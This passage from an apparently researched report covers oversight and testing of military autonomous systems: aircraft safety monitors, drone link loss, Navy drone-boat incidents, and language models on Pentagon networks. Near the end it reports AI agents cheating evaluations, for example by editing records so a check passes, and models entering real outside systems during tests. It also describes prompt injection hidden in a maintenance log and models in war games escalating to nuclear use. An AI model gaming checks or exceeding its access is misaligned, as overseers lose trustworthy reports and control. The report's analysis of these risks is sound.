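The number λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far inside the safe set and rises to 1 at the edge. The jet stayed within its altitude limits and its map boundary in every test. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g because the designers had used a simplified model of how the controls respond. These overshoots were harmless, but they show that the mathematical guarantee depends on the model's accuracy.

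The tests also showed a drawback of the margin. The guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the floor, and when the pilot kept pushing down, the jet bobbed up and down. A more forceful setting would have damped the motion but left the pilot with less control.

Engineers disagree about whether to blend two controllers or switch between them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues that blended systems are hard to verify because control passes continuously from one controller to the other, and it favours a plain switch where computing power and time are limited. A switch can "chatter", flicking back and forth near the edge of the safe set, which jolts the aircraft and wears out its moving parts. One remedy is to hold the backup manoeuvre until the danger has passed, as Auto GCAS does. The switch looks like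 the better choice for an aircraft with nobody aboard, since verification then matters more relative to a smooth ride.

A human flew the aircraft in these tests, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. The closest to direct evidence is a simulation in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), where a runtime assurance system corrected a neural network flying a model of the X-62A. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tried "enhanced safety rules" on the real aircraft to keep autonomous vehicles within limits their users set, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The announcement gave no results.

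### What the monitor cannot catch

A monitor enforces only the limits that someone has written down, using the measurements it receives. An agent can attack the wrong aircraft while respecting every limit on height, speed and separation. A monitor could check some rules about weapons because they are geometric, such as keeping a clear line of fire, and ACE trained and tested its agents on several of these. But a rule against shooting at friendly aircraft is useful only if the system can tell which aircraft are friendly, which the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 could not do.

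Faulty sensors are just as dangerous. If the altimeter in the worked example reads 100 metres too high, the monitor will start the pull-up 100 metres too low, and the aircraft will drop 100 metres below the floor. A bad sensor can even make the backup manoeuvre cause a crash. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its supporting systems for faults and does not intervene if it finds one. This rule is reasonable, but it means the pilot loses the protection when part of the aircraft has already failed.

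Damage has a similar effect, because the simulation assumes an undamaged aircraft. If the pull-up in the example produced 20 m/s² instead of 30, levelling out would take 300 metres. Engineers can have the monitor simulate a range of possible responses and plan for the worst one, but this shrinks the safe set and forbids still more manoeuvres.

It is harder to plan for limits that engineers haven't thought of. During some of the Guardrails flights, the X-62A lost speed rapidly, and nobody had set a limit that would have prevented it. Singletary and colleagues now suggest limiting how steeply the jet's nose may point. The airframe rule missing from the early ACE simulations was the same kind of oversight. Engineers often discover such gaps only by flying, which is a good reason to have a pilot aboard during early tests.

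Written limits can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden border. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may save the aircraft by crossing the border. Whether that is acceptable depends on whose border it is, so commanders should decide which limit takes priority before the flight.

A monitor also does not make a poor agent useful. An agent that keeps triggering the backup manoeuvre might never collide with anything, but it would not complete its mission. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. In the Pentagon's terms, runtime assurance can make an unreliable agent more governable, but the agent's reliability at its task still needs separate tests.

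### From test jets to aircraft with no pilot

AI agents had moved well beyond the X-62A by the end of 2026. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, had criticized the jet's tests for leaving out real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. The April 2026 tests addressed the lack of real sensors. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents used live data from an infrared pod to make 27 intercepts over eight flights. The other gaps matter more, because fighting a target that is jamming and dodging is much harder than intercepting one.

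Under its VENOM programme, the Air Force has also fitted ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets an agent fly them. A switch lets the pilot change between human and AI control. Announcing the flights in July, Valpiani, by then at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern warfare (DARPA (2026)).

The first machine-learning agents to fly the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, did so for three hours on July 25, 2023, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. Developers had prepared them with millions of hours of simulation and 10 flights on the X-62A. Thomas (2024) describes what took the place of the safety pilot:

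- Training in simulation taught the agents to stay within the limits.
- Command limiters cut any excessive input back to a set maximum or minimum.
- "Envelope trips" disabled the agent if the aircraft went beyond its limits on speed or altitude.
- As a second line of defence, the agent disabled itself when it passed a limit.

These trips are cruder than the predictive monitor in the worked example because they act only after the aircraft has crossed a limit. Engineers therefore have to set the limits well short of real danger, which leaves the aircraft less room to fly. But trips are easy to understand and test, so they were probably the right choice for a first flight with nobody aboard.

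The aircraft that the Air Force intends to buy in large numbers are its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Kendall said that ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. Officials want 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to Stassis (2026), in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*. Recent tests have come quickly:

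| Date | Test |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anduril's YFQ-44A begins flight tests, flying semi-autonomously |
| October 2026 | Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A makes its first fully autonomous flight |
| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot controls a YFQ-44A from the cockpit |
| December 2026 | A YFQ-42 launches an air-to-air missile from its internal bay |

The F-22 test matters most for governability because the Air Force plans to use F-22 pilots as the first airborne "quarterbacks" for these drones (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported the missile launch on December 2. The launch is a milestone for the aircraft, but releasing a missile safely does not show that a drone can choose the right target. The Pentagon's directive would normally require senior review of a drone whose software chose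 its own targets. In December, four of the aircraft were taking part in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

A person in another aircraft or on the ground can order a drone to stop what it is doing, but only while the radio link works. Automatic trips need no link, but once one disables the AI agent, something else has to fly the aircraft. This is where an uncrewed jet differs most from the X-62A, whose safety pilot has the controls after disengaging the AI. On a drone, another program has to take over.

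Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery controller, which gets the aircraft out of immediate danger and hands control back, from a reversionary controller, which replaces a misbehaving controller for the rest of the flight. Auto GCAS is a recovery controller and can't land a jet. An uncrewed aircraft also needs a reversionary controller, and testers have to show that it can fly the aircraft home and land it from any state the failed agent leaves it in, including low, slow and upside down.

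## Drone boats and loitering munitions: stopping a system that has lost its link

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before it dives at a target and explodes. Its operator can call it off only while the radio link works. An uncrewed jet that loses its link can switch to a backup program and fly home, but most loitering munitions make only one flight, and they still carry explosives after losing contact. Drone boats are slower, but one that nobody can stop endangers every vessel near it.

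### Why militaries build weapons that carry on alone

The simplest way to break a link is to jam it by broadcasting noise on the frequencies the drone's receiver uses. The jammer usually has the advantage because it is closer to the drone than the operator is, and in open air a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 km from it, the noise arrives 100 times stronger than the command. The link therefore tends to fail near the target, where an order to abort would matter most.

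An enemy can also take bearings on the operator's transmissions and shell the place they come from. If he has the right codes, he can use the recall channel to stop the system himself.

Jamming satellite navigation is a separate problem from cutting the control link, which stops a drone from receiving orders. Without satellite navigation, a drone may be unable to determine its position. The American company Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war, and they struggled against Russian jamming. According to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, a person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming and that a newer model had addressed them. Russia has since fitted its long-range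 Geran drones with software that navigates by stored map images, as Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*.

Both armies also use software on the drone to steer the last part of the attack. On Russia's Molniya, a cheap strike drone made of foam and plywood, the operator picks an object in the video and locks on to it. The software follows the object by its movement and its contrast with the background, and keeps steering if the signal is lost. It does not classify the object, so it can't tell a tank from a tractor. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* found that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has this tracking feature. According to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian drone-regiment analyst described a similar ability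 on his own side in August 2026.

It is harder to say how often these attacks hit the target the operator chose. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and had trouble following moving targets. The technology has probably improved since, but most newer accounts come from people aligned with one side in the war.

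Some drones avoid losing the link by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block. Both armies turned to these in large numbers while machine vision was immature, although the cable adds weight and shortens the flight. Other drones form a mesh network, in which each passes signals on to the next. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reported that Russia was using one to strike Kyiv precisely with long-range drones. For governability, a link that survives is better than any substitute, because an operator who can still see the target can still change his mind. But he also uses the link to aim, so an enemy will attack it regardless of why it is there.

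### What is known about the V2U

Russia's V2U is a loitering munition that, according to some accounts, needs no operator after launch. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published details of it on June 9, 2025, and said the drone's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

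Investigators examining V2U wreckage found a camera, a store of images for navigation and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run AI models in flight. The early drones also had a mobile-phone router with a Ukrainian SIM card that let a pilot fly them by video, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). CSIS reports that drones recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems, but those recovered in October and November had no communication equipment.

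A V2U without a modem can't be jammed through its control link, and nobody can recall it. Its hardware doesn't show how it picks targets, because the camera and computer are also used for navigation, and a crew could load a particular target before launch. The software is a better clue, since the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program that finds objects in images, like Project Maven's detectors. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cautions that the drone could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself only if its developers had trained the models well.

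The best-known account of V2Us choosing their own targets is inconclusive. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, said that seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 after detecting vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. CSIS treats the attack as a sign that the drones selected targets autonomously and even made decisions as a group. Long War Journal is more cautious. It suggests that if the drones did choose the targets, the AI may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its programmers may have counted civilian vehicles as targets because soldiers often use them. Alternatively, a pilot may have chosen the market, since V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems.

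Reports from 2026 point further towards autonomy. In July, Beskrestnov described a Molniya that had hit a Ukrainian facility and had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. He forecast that navigation, target acquisition and attack "will become fully autonomous" (quoted in Litnarovych, 2026, *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*). In August, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that investigators had recovered a drone's recognition code unencrypted and readable. Such code is better evidence than a list of parts because it can show what kinds of object the program is meant to detect, though it can't by itself explain why the drone dived at those three people.

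A United Nations report in 2021 described an earlier case in which Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this, according to Just Security, and the question was never clearly resolved.

### Substitutes for a live link

Designers first have to decide what the weapon should do when it stops receiving signals from its operator. A control station can send a short signal every second or so, and the drone can treat the link as lost after missing several in a row. A weapon that needs continuing permission to attack gives the enemy an easy defence, because jamming the link stops the attack. If the weapon instead attacks unless an operator forbids it, jamming leaves nobody able to correct a mistake.

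Most real weapons would need something in between, built from limits that the drone can apply by itself.

| Substitute | What it prevents | What it lets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | An attack long after the operator lost contact | Any mistake before time runs out | Targets that take longer to reach or find |
| Area limit | Attacks outside a boundary | Wrong targets inside it, and errors about the drone's own position | Targets that cross the boundary |
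| Return on loss of signal | An attack that nobody can call off | A live warhead flying back over friendly troops | Up to half the range, and a mission that any jammer can end |
| Self-destruction on loss of signal | A later attack, and capture of a working weapon | Blast and debris wherever the link fails | A munition every time the enemy jams one |
| Approval of a target before the link fails | A target that no person chose | Changes at the scene, and software that slips to another object | A clear view and a working link until late in the flight |
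| Restricted target types | Attacks on anything correctly recognised as another type | Friendly or civilian objects of the same type | Targets that can hide the feature the weapon looks for |

Suppose a munition flies at 50 metres per second and is out of contact for 60 seconds. It travels

50 × 60 = 3,000 metres, or 3 km.

If nobody knows which way the system turned, after one minute it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 3 km and an area of about 28 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so after five minutes the radius is 15 km and the area is about 707 square kilometres.

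A time limit long enough for a munition to get through jamming is also long enough for the scene at the target to change. Suppose the enemy has a jammer that blocks the link within 5 km of a headquarters, and the munition needs 100 seconds to cross that distance. If it must abort after 60 seconds without contact, it stops 2 km short and the jammer has protected the headquarters. If the limit is 100 seconds, the munition can get through, but in that time a bus travelling at 10 metres per second can cover a kilometre and stop outside the door, and the operator cannot react.

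Adding an area limit greatly reduces the area the munition could strike. In 100 seconds it could reach any point within 5 km, an area of about 79 square kilometres. Forbidding strikes more than 500 metres from the headquarters cuts that by 99 percent, to 0.8 square kilometres. This barely hinders an attack on a building, but a truck driving away at 15 metres per second would be outside the boundary in 33 seconds. The boundary also works only if the munition can determine its position, and the same enemy may be jamming its satellite navigation. A timer needs only a clock, so it is sensible to use both limits, as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires.

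Approving the target beforehand keeps a person's judgement in the attack, but the approval has to reach the munition before jamming cuts the link. The Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on small first-person-view drones, which pilots fly by live video, can't recognise a target 500 metres away. At 50 metres per second, a munition covers that distance in ten seconds. In the example, the munition would be 4.5 km inside the jammed zone before its camera could show the operator what he was attacking. He would have to approve the target using another source, such as pictures from a reconnaissance drone, and rely on the munition to find the same object.

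Restricting a weapon to certain types of target works best when those targets emit something that few other objects do. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks radar transmitters, so it would ignore a bus outside a headquarters. It could still hit a friendly radar or one beside a hospital. An enemy can also evade it by switching the radar off, but can't use the radar while it is off. Soldiers don't emit anything that distinguishes them as clearly from farmers, so the method is much less useful against people.

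Returning or self-destructing can be dangerous even when the software works as designed. A munition that flies home may lead the enemy to its crew, and one that self-destructs as soon as it loses the link may explode over a town. Diving into an empty field chosen before launch would be safer if the drone can find the field. Russia appears to have made the opposite choice over Kyiv. Beskrestnov said in December 2026 that Russian drones knocked off target there now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). If he is right, successfully defending one building can cause the drone to hit a neighbouring one.

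### The US Navy's drone boats in 2025

Operators can lose control of an autonomous system without enemy interference. The US Navy had three serious failures with drone boats between May and July 2025, all in its own tests.

In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. More than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. A Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, describes crews towing boats ashore overnight until 9 a.m. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in the follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if the software configuration was not corrected at once. Stopping is often a good response to a fault, but a boat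 that stops among other boats at night obstructs them.

In June, support vessels were towing drone boats out of a harbour in California, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy off, when one of the drones suddenly switched into autonomous mode and moved when it shouldn't have. The boats were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), made by BlackSea Technologies, and the one that switched modes was running software from L3Harris. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, describes the incident in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

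The drone boat's software required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied to the towboat. The drone boat sped away, pulled against the line and swung from side to side until it capsized the towboat and threw the captain into the water. Then it turned and came towards him. He had no way to take control of it. Another captain put his vessel between them, and a third boat pulled the man out without serious injury. The whole incident took three minutes.

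Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock on autonomous mode. L3Harris replied that the operator was not its employee and that its software had proved able to control a mix of vessels. The operator's mistake explains why the boat activated, but not why a safety rule about distance had no exception for a boat under tow, which could not follow the rule without dragging the other vessel along. Unlike the X-62A, this boat had no safe backup manoeuvre until someone cut the line.

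In July 2025 a drone boat stalled off California during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best vessels. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the impact. Jeans, the Reuters reporter who revealed the collision that August, did not identify the software on either boat. A source told him that the collision and an earlier incident in June both involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software.

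The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon described its testing as "competitive and iterative". After the collision, its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in November 2025. Anduril responded to reports of these and other failures in a blog post, admitting "We do fail … a lot" and calling such failures an unavoidable part of development.

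Anduril's defence is reasonable for failures that the testers planned for. Engineers who never see a failure in testing are probably not testing hard enough, and finding the June fault in a harbour was much better than finding it in a war. But the defence does not cover a towboat captain in the water, because the testers had not planned for that.

Manson reports that the boats now have a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. Rival companies also agreed to share safety lessons. These fixes are cheap and directly address the June mistake, but as she describes them, neither the button nor the display would let a nearby crew stop a boat that had already started moving.

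### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The June and July tests took place under deadline pressure from Replicator, a $1 billion programme that the Pentagon launched in August 2023 to counter China's larger forces. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, wanted systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many", as Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. The programme was meant to deliver several thousand expendable autonomous vehicles within two years, but had delivered hundreds by the August 2025 deadline.

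Replicator's boats were also meant to do more than the Ukrainian boats that inspired them. Ukraine drove back Russia's Black Sea Fleet with drone boats that cost about $250,000 each and that people mostly steered remotely. The American boats, at up to a few million dollars each, were meant to move in swarms without human command. Ukraine's success therefore supports buying many drone boats, but it provides little evidence about whether they should be autonomous. The better argument for the American design is that China might jam links around Taiwan more effectively than Russia did in the Black Sea.

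Manson wrote that Replicator's creators had not been comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel, but in July 2026 a GARC took part in its first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). In September the Navy ordered 30 larger drone ships from three companies. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*, called this an important step in an area where the Navy had persistently struggled. By late October a medium-sized drone vessel was on its first deployment (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*). These are signs of growing confidence, but the Navy has not published failure rates that would show whether it is justified.

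On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. Hegseth said Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants the command to link operators directly with entrepreneurs and to put money and decisions closer to front-line units.

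An internal memo of November 30 gives the Pentagon until January 7, 2027, to nominate a commander and until October 1 to reach initial operating capability. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law. The command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", but does not mention reliability or recall.

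Putting operators and engineers in one organisation could improve both reliability and governability. A crew that sees a drone misbehave could report it to the programmers the same day, and one headquarters could set a common rule for what every drone does when its link fails. The risk is that the command will judge updates by how quickly they reach the front, even though an update may also change how a weapon behaves after it loses its link.

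### Whether expendable systems can be less reliable

The argument for accepting lower reliability is that nobody is aboard and the next drone costs little. If each drone has a 60 percent chance of hitting its target and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99 percent.

A single expensive drone that works 95 percent of the time does worse than several cheap ones. CSIS puts the basic Molniya at about $300 and the Lancet at about $50,000, so five Molniyas cost about $1,500. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 and only 400 Lancets. For failures in which the drone falls into a field, the argument for cheap drones is correct, and insisting on near-perfect drones would leave an army with too few of them.

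Cheap drones can be allowed to miss their targets more often than costly ones, but they must be less likely to harm anyone else, because an army launches more of them. If one launch in 1,000 ended in an attack on the wrong people, 2,200 launches a month would lead to about two such attacks a month. An army that replaces one costly drone with five cheap ones has to make each of them one-fifth as likely to attack the wrong people to keep the overall risk the same.

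The calculation for five drones also assumes that they fail independently. The boats that idled in May 2025 ran the same software and stopped together. If there is a 10 percent chance that a bad update or one strong jammer disables every drone at once, the chance of success can't exceed 90 percent, no matter how many the army launches.

How much risk is acceptable still depends on who is nearby. A unit under assault might reasonably send a drone with poor target recognition over a front line that civilians have left, since soldiers could die if the unit held it back. Sending the same drone over a city would be indefensible. An area limit can help by keeping a crude weapon where its faults do the least harm.

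Low prices make testing easier. By the formula used for Maven's detector, 2,995 trials without a harmful fault would show that such faults occur in fewer than one launch in 1,000. At $300 a drone, that is about $900,000 in hardware, though the trials would need realistic jamming and realistic bystanders. The Navy can't test its new drone ships this way because they cost around $40 million each, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*. They are also large enough to seriously damage any ship they hit.

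## Language models on military networks

Since December 2025 the Pentagon has offered large language models to nearly all its staff for whatever they need to read, write or plan. These models produce text in reply to almost any request, whereas an image detector or a drone boat has one main job that testers can specify in advance.

### What the Pentagon has fielded

On December 9, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) reported that the site was meant for almost the entire workforce, about three million people. In a memo, Hegseth offered the service for tasks such as writing documents and doing research, according to Arroyo's *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military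 AI Platform* (2025). The service could handle controlled unclassified information, which is neither secret nor public. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on August 31, 2026.

Before the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By September 2026, 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million of them used it nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). That same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer said it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). Both figures can be right only if the officials were counting different things, such as people and accounts.

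Staff can also build agents, which are models set up to carry out several steps on their own, such as searching files, filling in a form and drafting a message. Google added a tool for building agents with little or no programming in March 2026, according to Kelly (2026), a vice president at the company. By late April, staff had built 100,000 agents.

The models on classified networks do more sensitive work. Anthropic's Claude was the only model on those networks until 2026. On May 1 of that year, the Pentagon announced agreements with other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their services in classified settings. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude by September 10, after a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on military use.

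The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026) describes two military uses of AI. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used generative AI to write operations orders for Latin America in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to 12 months. In the war with Iran, the military paired Claude with the Maven Smart System to sift classified data from satellites and surveillance. Together they suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions.

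Officials who use GenAI.mil gave Vincent mixed accounts. One refuses to look at any staff product that hasn't been through AI at least once. Another pays for Claude at home and finishes work there in 20 minutes that takes four hours on government systems. On those systems, the official "can't build agents" or connect the model to an inbox. Colleagues had built 100,000 agents, so the official may have meant agents that can act in other software.

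### Why defined uses fit these models badly

The Pentagon's reliability principle requires "explicit, well-defined uses". For a system that detects missile launchers, a definition can name the satellites, the terrain and the season. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon named planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for the military version of ChatGPT. These are closer to broad areas of work than to well-defined uses. A logistics officer might ask the model to summarise a maintenance report and then to estimate fuel for a convoy, and its score on the first task is a poor guide to its performance on the second. Testers also can't draw a representative sample of tasks, because users keep inventing new ones.

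Answers also vary between runs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A single different word can lead two runs of the same question to different conclusions. Operators can make the program always pick the most likely word, which removes most of this variation, but rewording the question can still change the answer.

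A single test score doesn't show how a model's errors are distributed. A model that scores 90 percent on 100 questions might always get the same 90 right and the other ten wrong, or it might get every question right nine times in ten. In the first case, testers can find the ten bad questions and warn users about them, but asking again doesn't help. In the second, the model can get any question wrong, but asking five times and taking the majority answer raises accuracy to about 99 percent. Testers have to run each question several times to tell these cases apart, which multiplies the work of testing.

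A model may not stay in use for long. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent that "every month this industry changes", perhaps every week, and gave this as the reason to have several suppliers. The Pentagon also wants to field new models within 30 days of their release. An evaluation that takes four months can easily end after the model it tested has been replaced.

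Agents add a problem of arithmetic. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to prepare a supply plan, such as reading the stock records, working out fuel and booking transport, and that it gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets every step right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 percent.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
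| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

The agent would need to succeed at about 99.95 percent of steps to finish the 20-step plan correctly 99 percent of the time. Demonstrating that step success rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 6,000 steps without an error, by the formula used for Maven's detector.

Real agents may do better than the figures in the table, because their errors are not always independent and they can check their own work. An agent that catches and repairs half its mistakes raises its success rate to 99.5 percent per step and about 90 percent for the whole plan. But if it misreads the fuel stock at step three and doesn't notice, the plan will be wrong even if the next 17 steps are faultless.

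### Testing the application

The most practical approach is to test each application instead of the model. An application here means the model, its written instructions, the documents it can search, the actions it may take and the people who check its output. Gemini has no defined use until someone assigns it one, such as summarising helicopter maintenance logs for a mechanic.

Testers of that application could begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. They might take 300 old logs in which experienced mechanics had marked every fault, then count how many faults the summaries omit and how many they invent. The next step is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, for example by hiding in a log an instruction to report the aircraft as fit to fly. In a trial with users, some mechanics would work from the summaries and others from the full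 logs, and testers would compare how long they took and how many faults they missed. An application that does well on the benchmark can still do harm in the trial, for instance if mechanics stop opening the logs.

The Pentagon adopted much of this approach for software in an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that its organisations must set risk requirements for each use of AI, confirm before deployment that the AI performs well enough, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Developers must treat AI-written code as "unverified input", and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. Code is easier to check than an intelligence summary because engineers can run it and see whether it works.

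Testing every application to a high standard is not feasible. Staff had built 100,000 agents by April, and giving each one the 299-trial test described for Maven would take about 30 million trials. Most of the agents don't need that much testing. An error by an agent that fills in travel forms only means that someone's form is returned, but an agent that ranks targets needs far more than 299 trials. Someone has to sort the agents by how serious their errors would be, and sort them again when users find new purposes for them.

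Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that models should be "fit for purpose" and the right size for their use. He was worried about a shortage of computing power, but a small model with one job is also much easier to specify and test.

Officials have offered other evidence that is weaker than it sounds. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT "after months of security testing". All three companies' models on the site have cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for handling sensitive unclassified data. But a system that protects data can still give wrong answers about it. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but users can like fluent answers that are wrong.

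Even a good score on a task may not show that the model can do it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Cheating here means completing a task by exploiting a flaw in it. For example, a military agent told to make two sets of supply records agree might edit one set to match the other, and a tester who looked only at the result would pass it.

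Testing agents also requires precautions and time. Models from several companies entered real outside systems during security tests in 2026, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported. Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with each model before its release.

Refusals are easy to count but hard to interpret. Commercial models decline some requests, and an analyst who can't get a summary of a report on explosives would call that a failure to perform. *The Intercept* obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI says that this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer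 first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A low refusal rate is a poor target by itself, because a model that makes up a figure when it lacks the information hasn't refused. Testers therefore need to count unjustified answers as well as unjustified refusals.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Much of the published evidence on how these models make military judgements comes from war games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

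On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. Both sides chose at the same time, from options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side that had the accident.

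| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one case, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two cases, both through accidents) |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost all the games without a deadline and won three quarters of those with one. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing.

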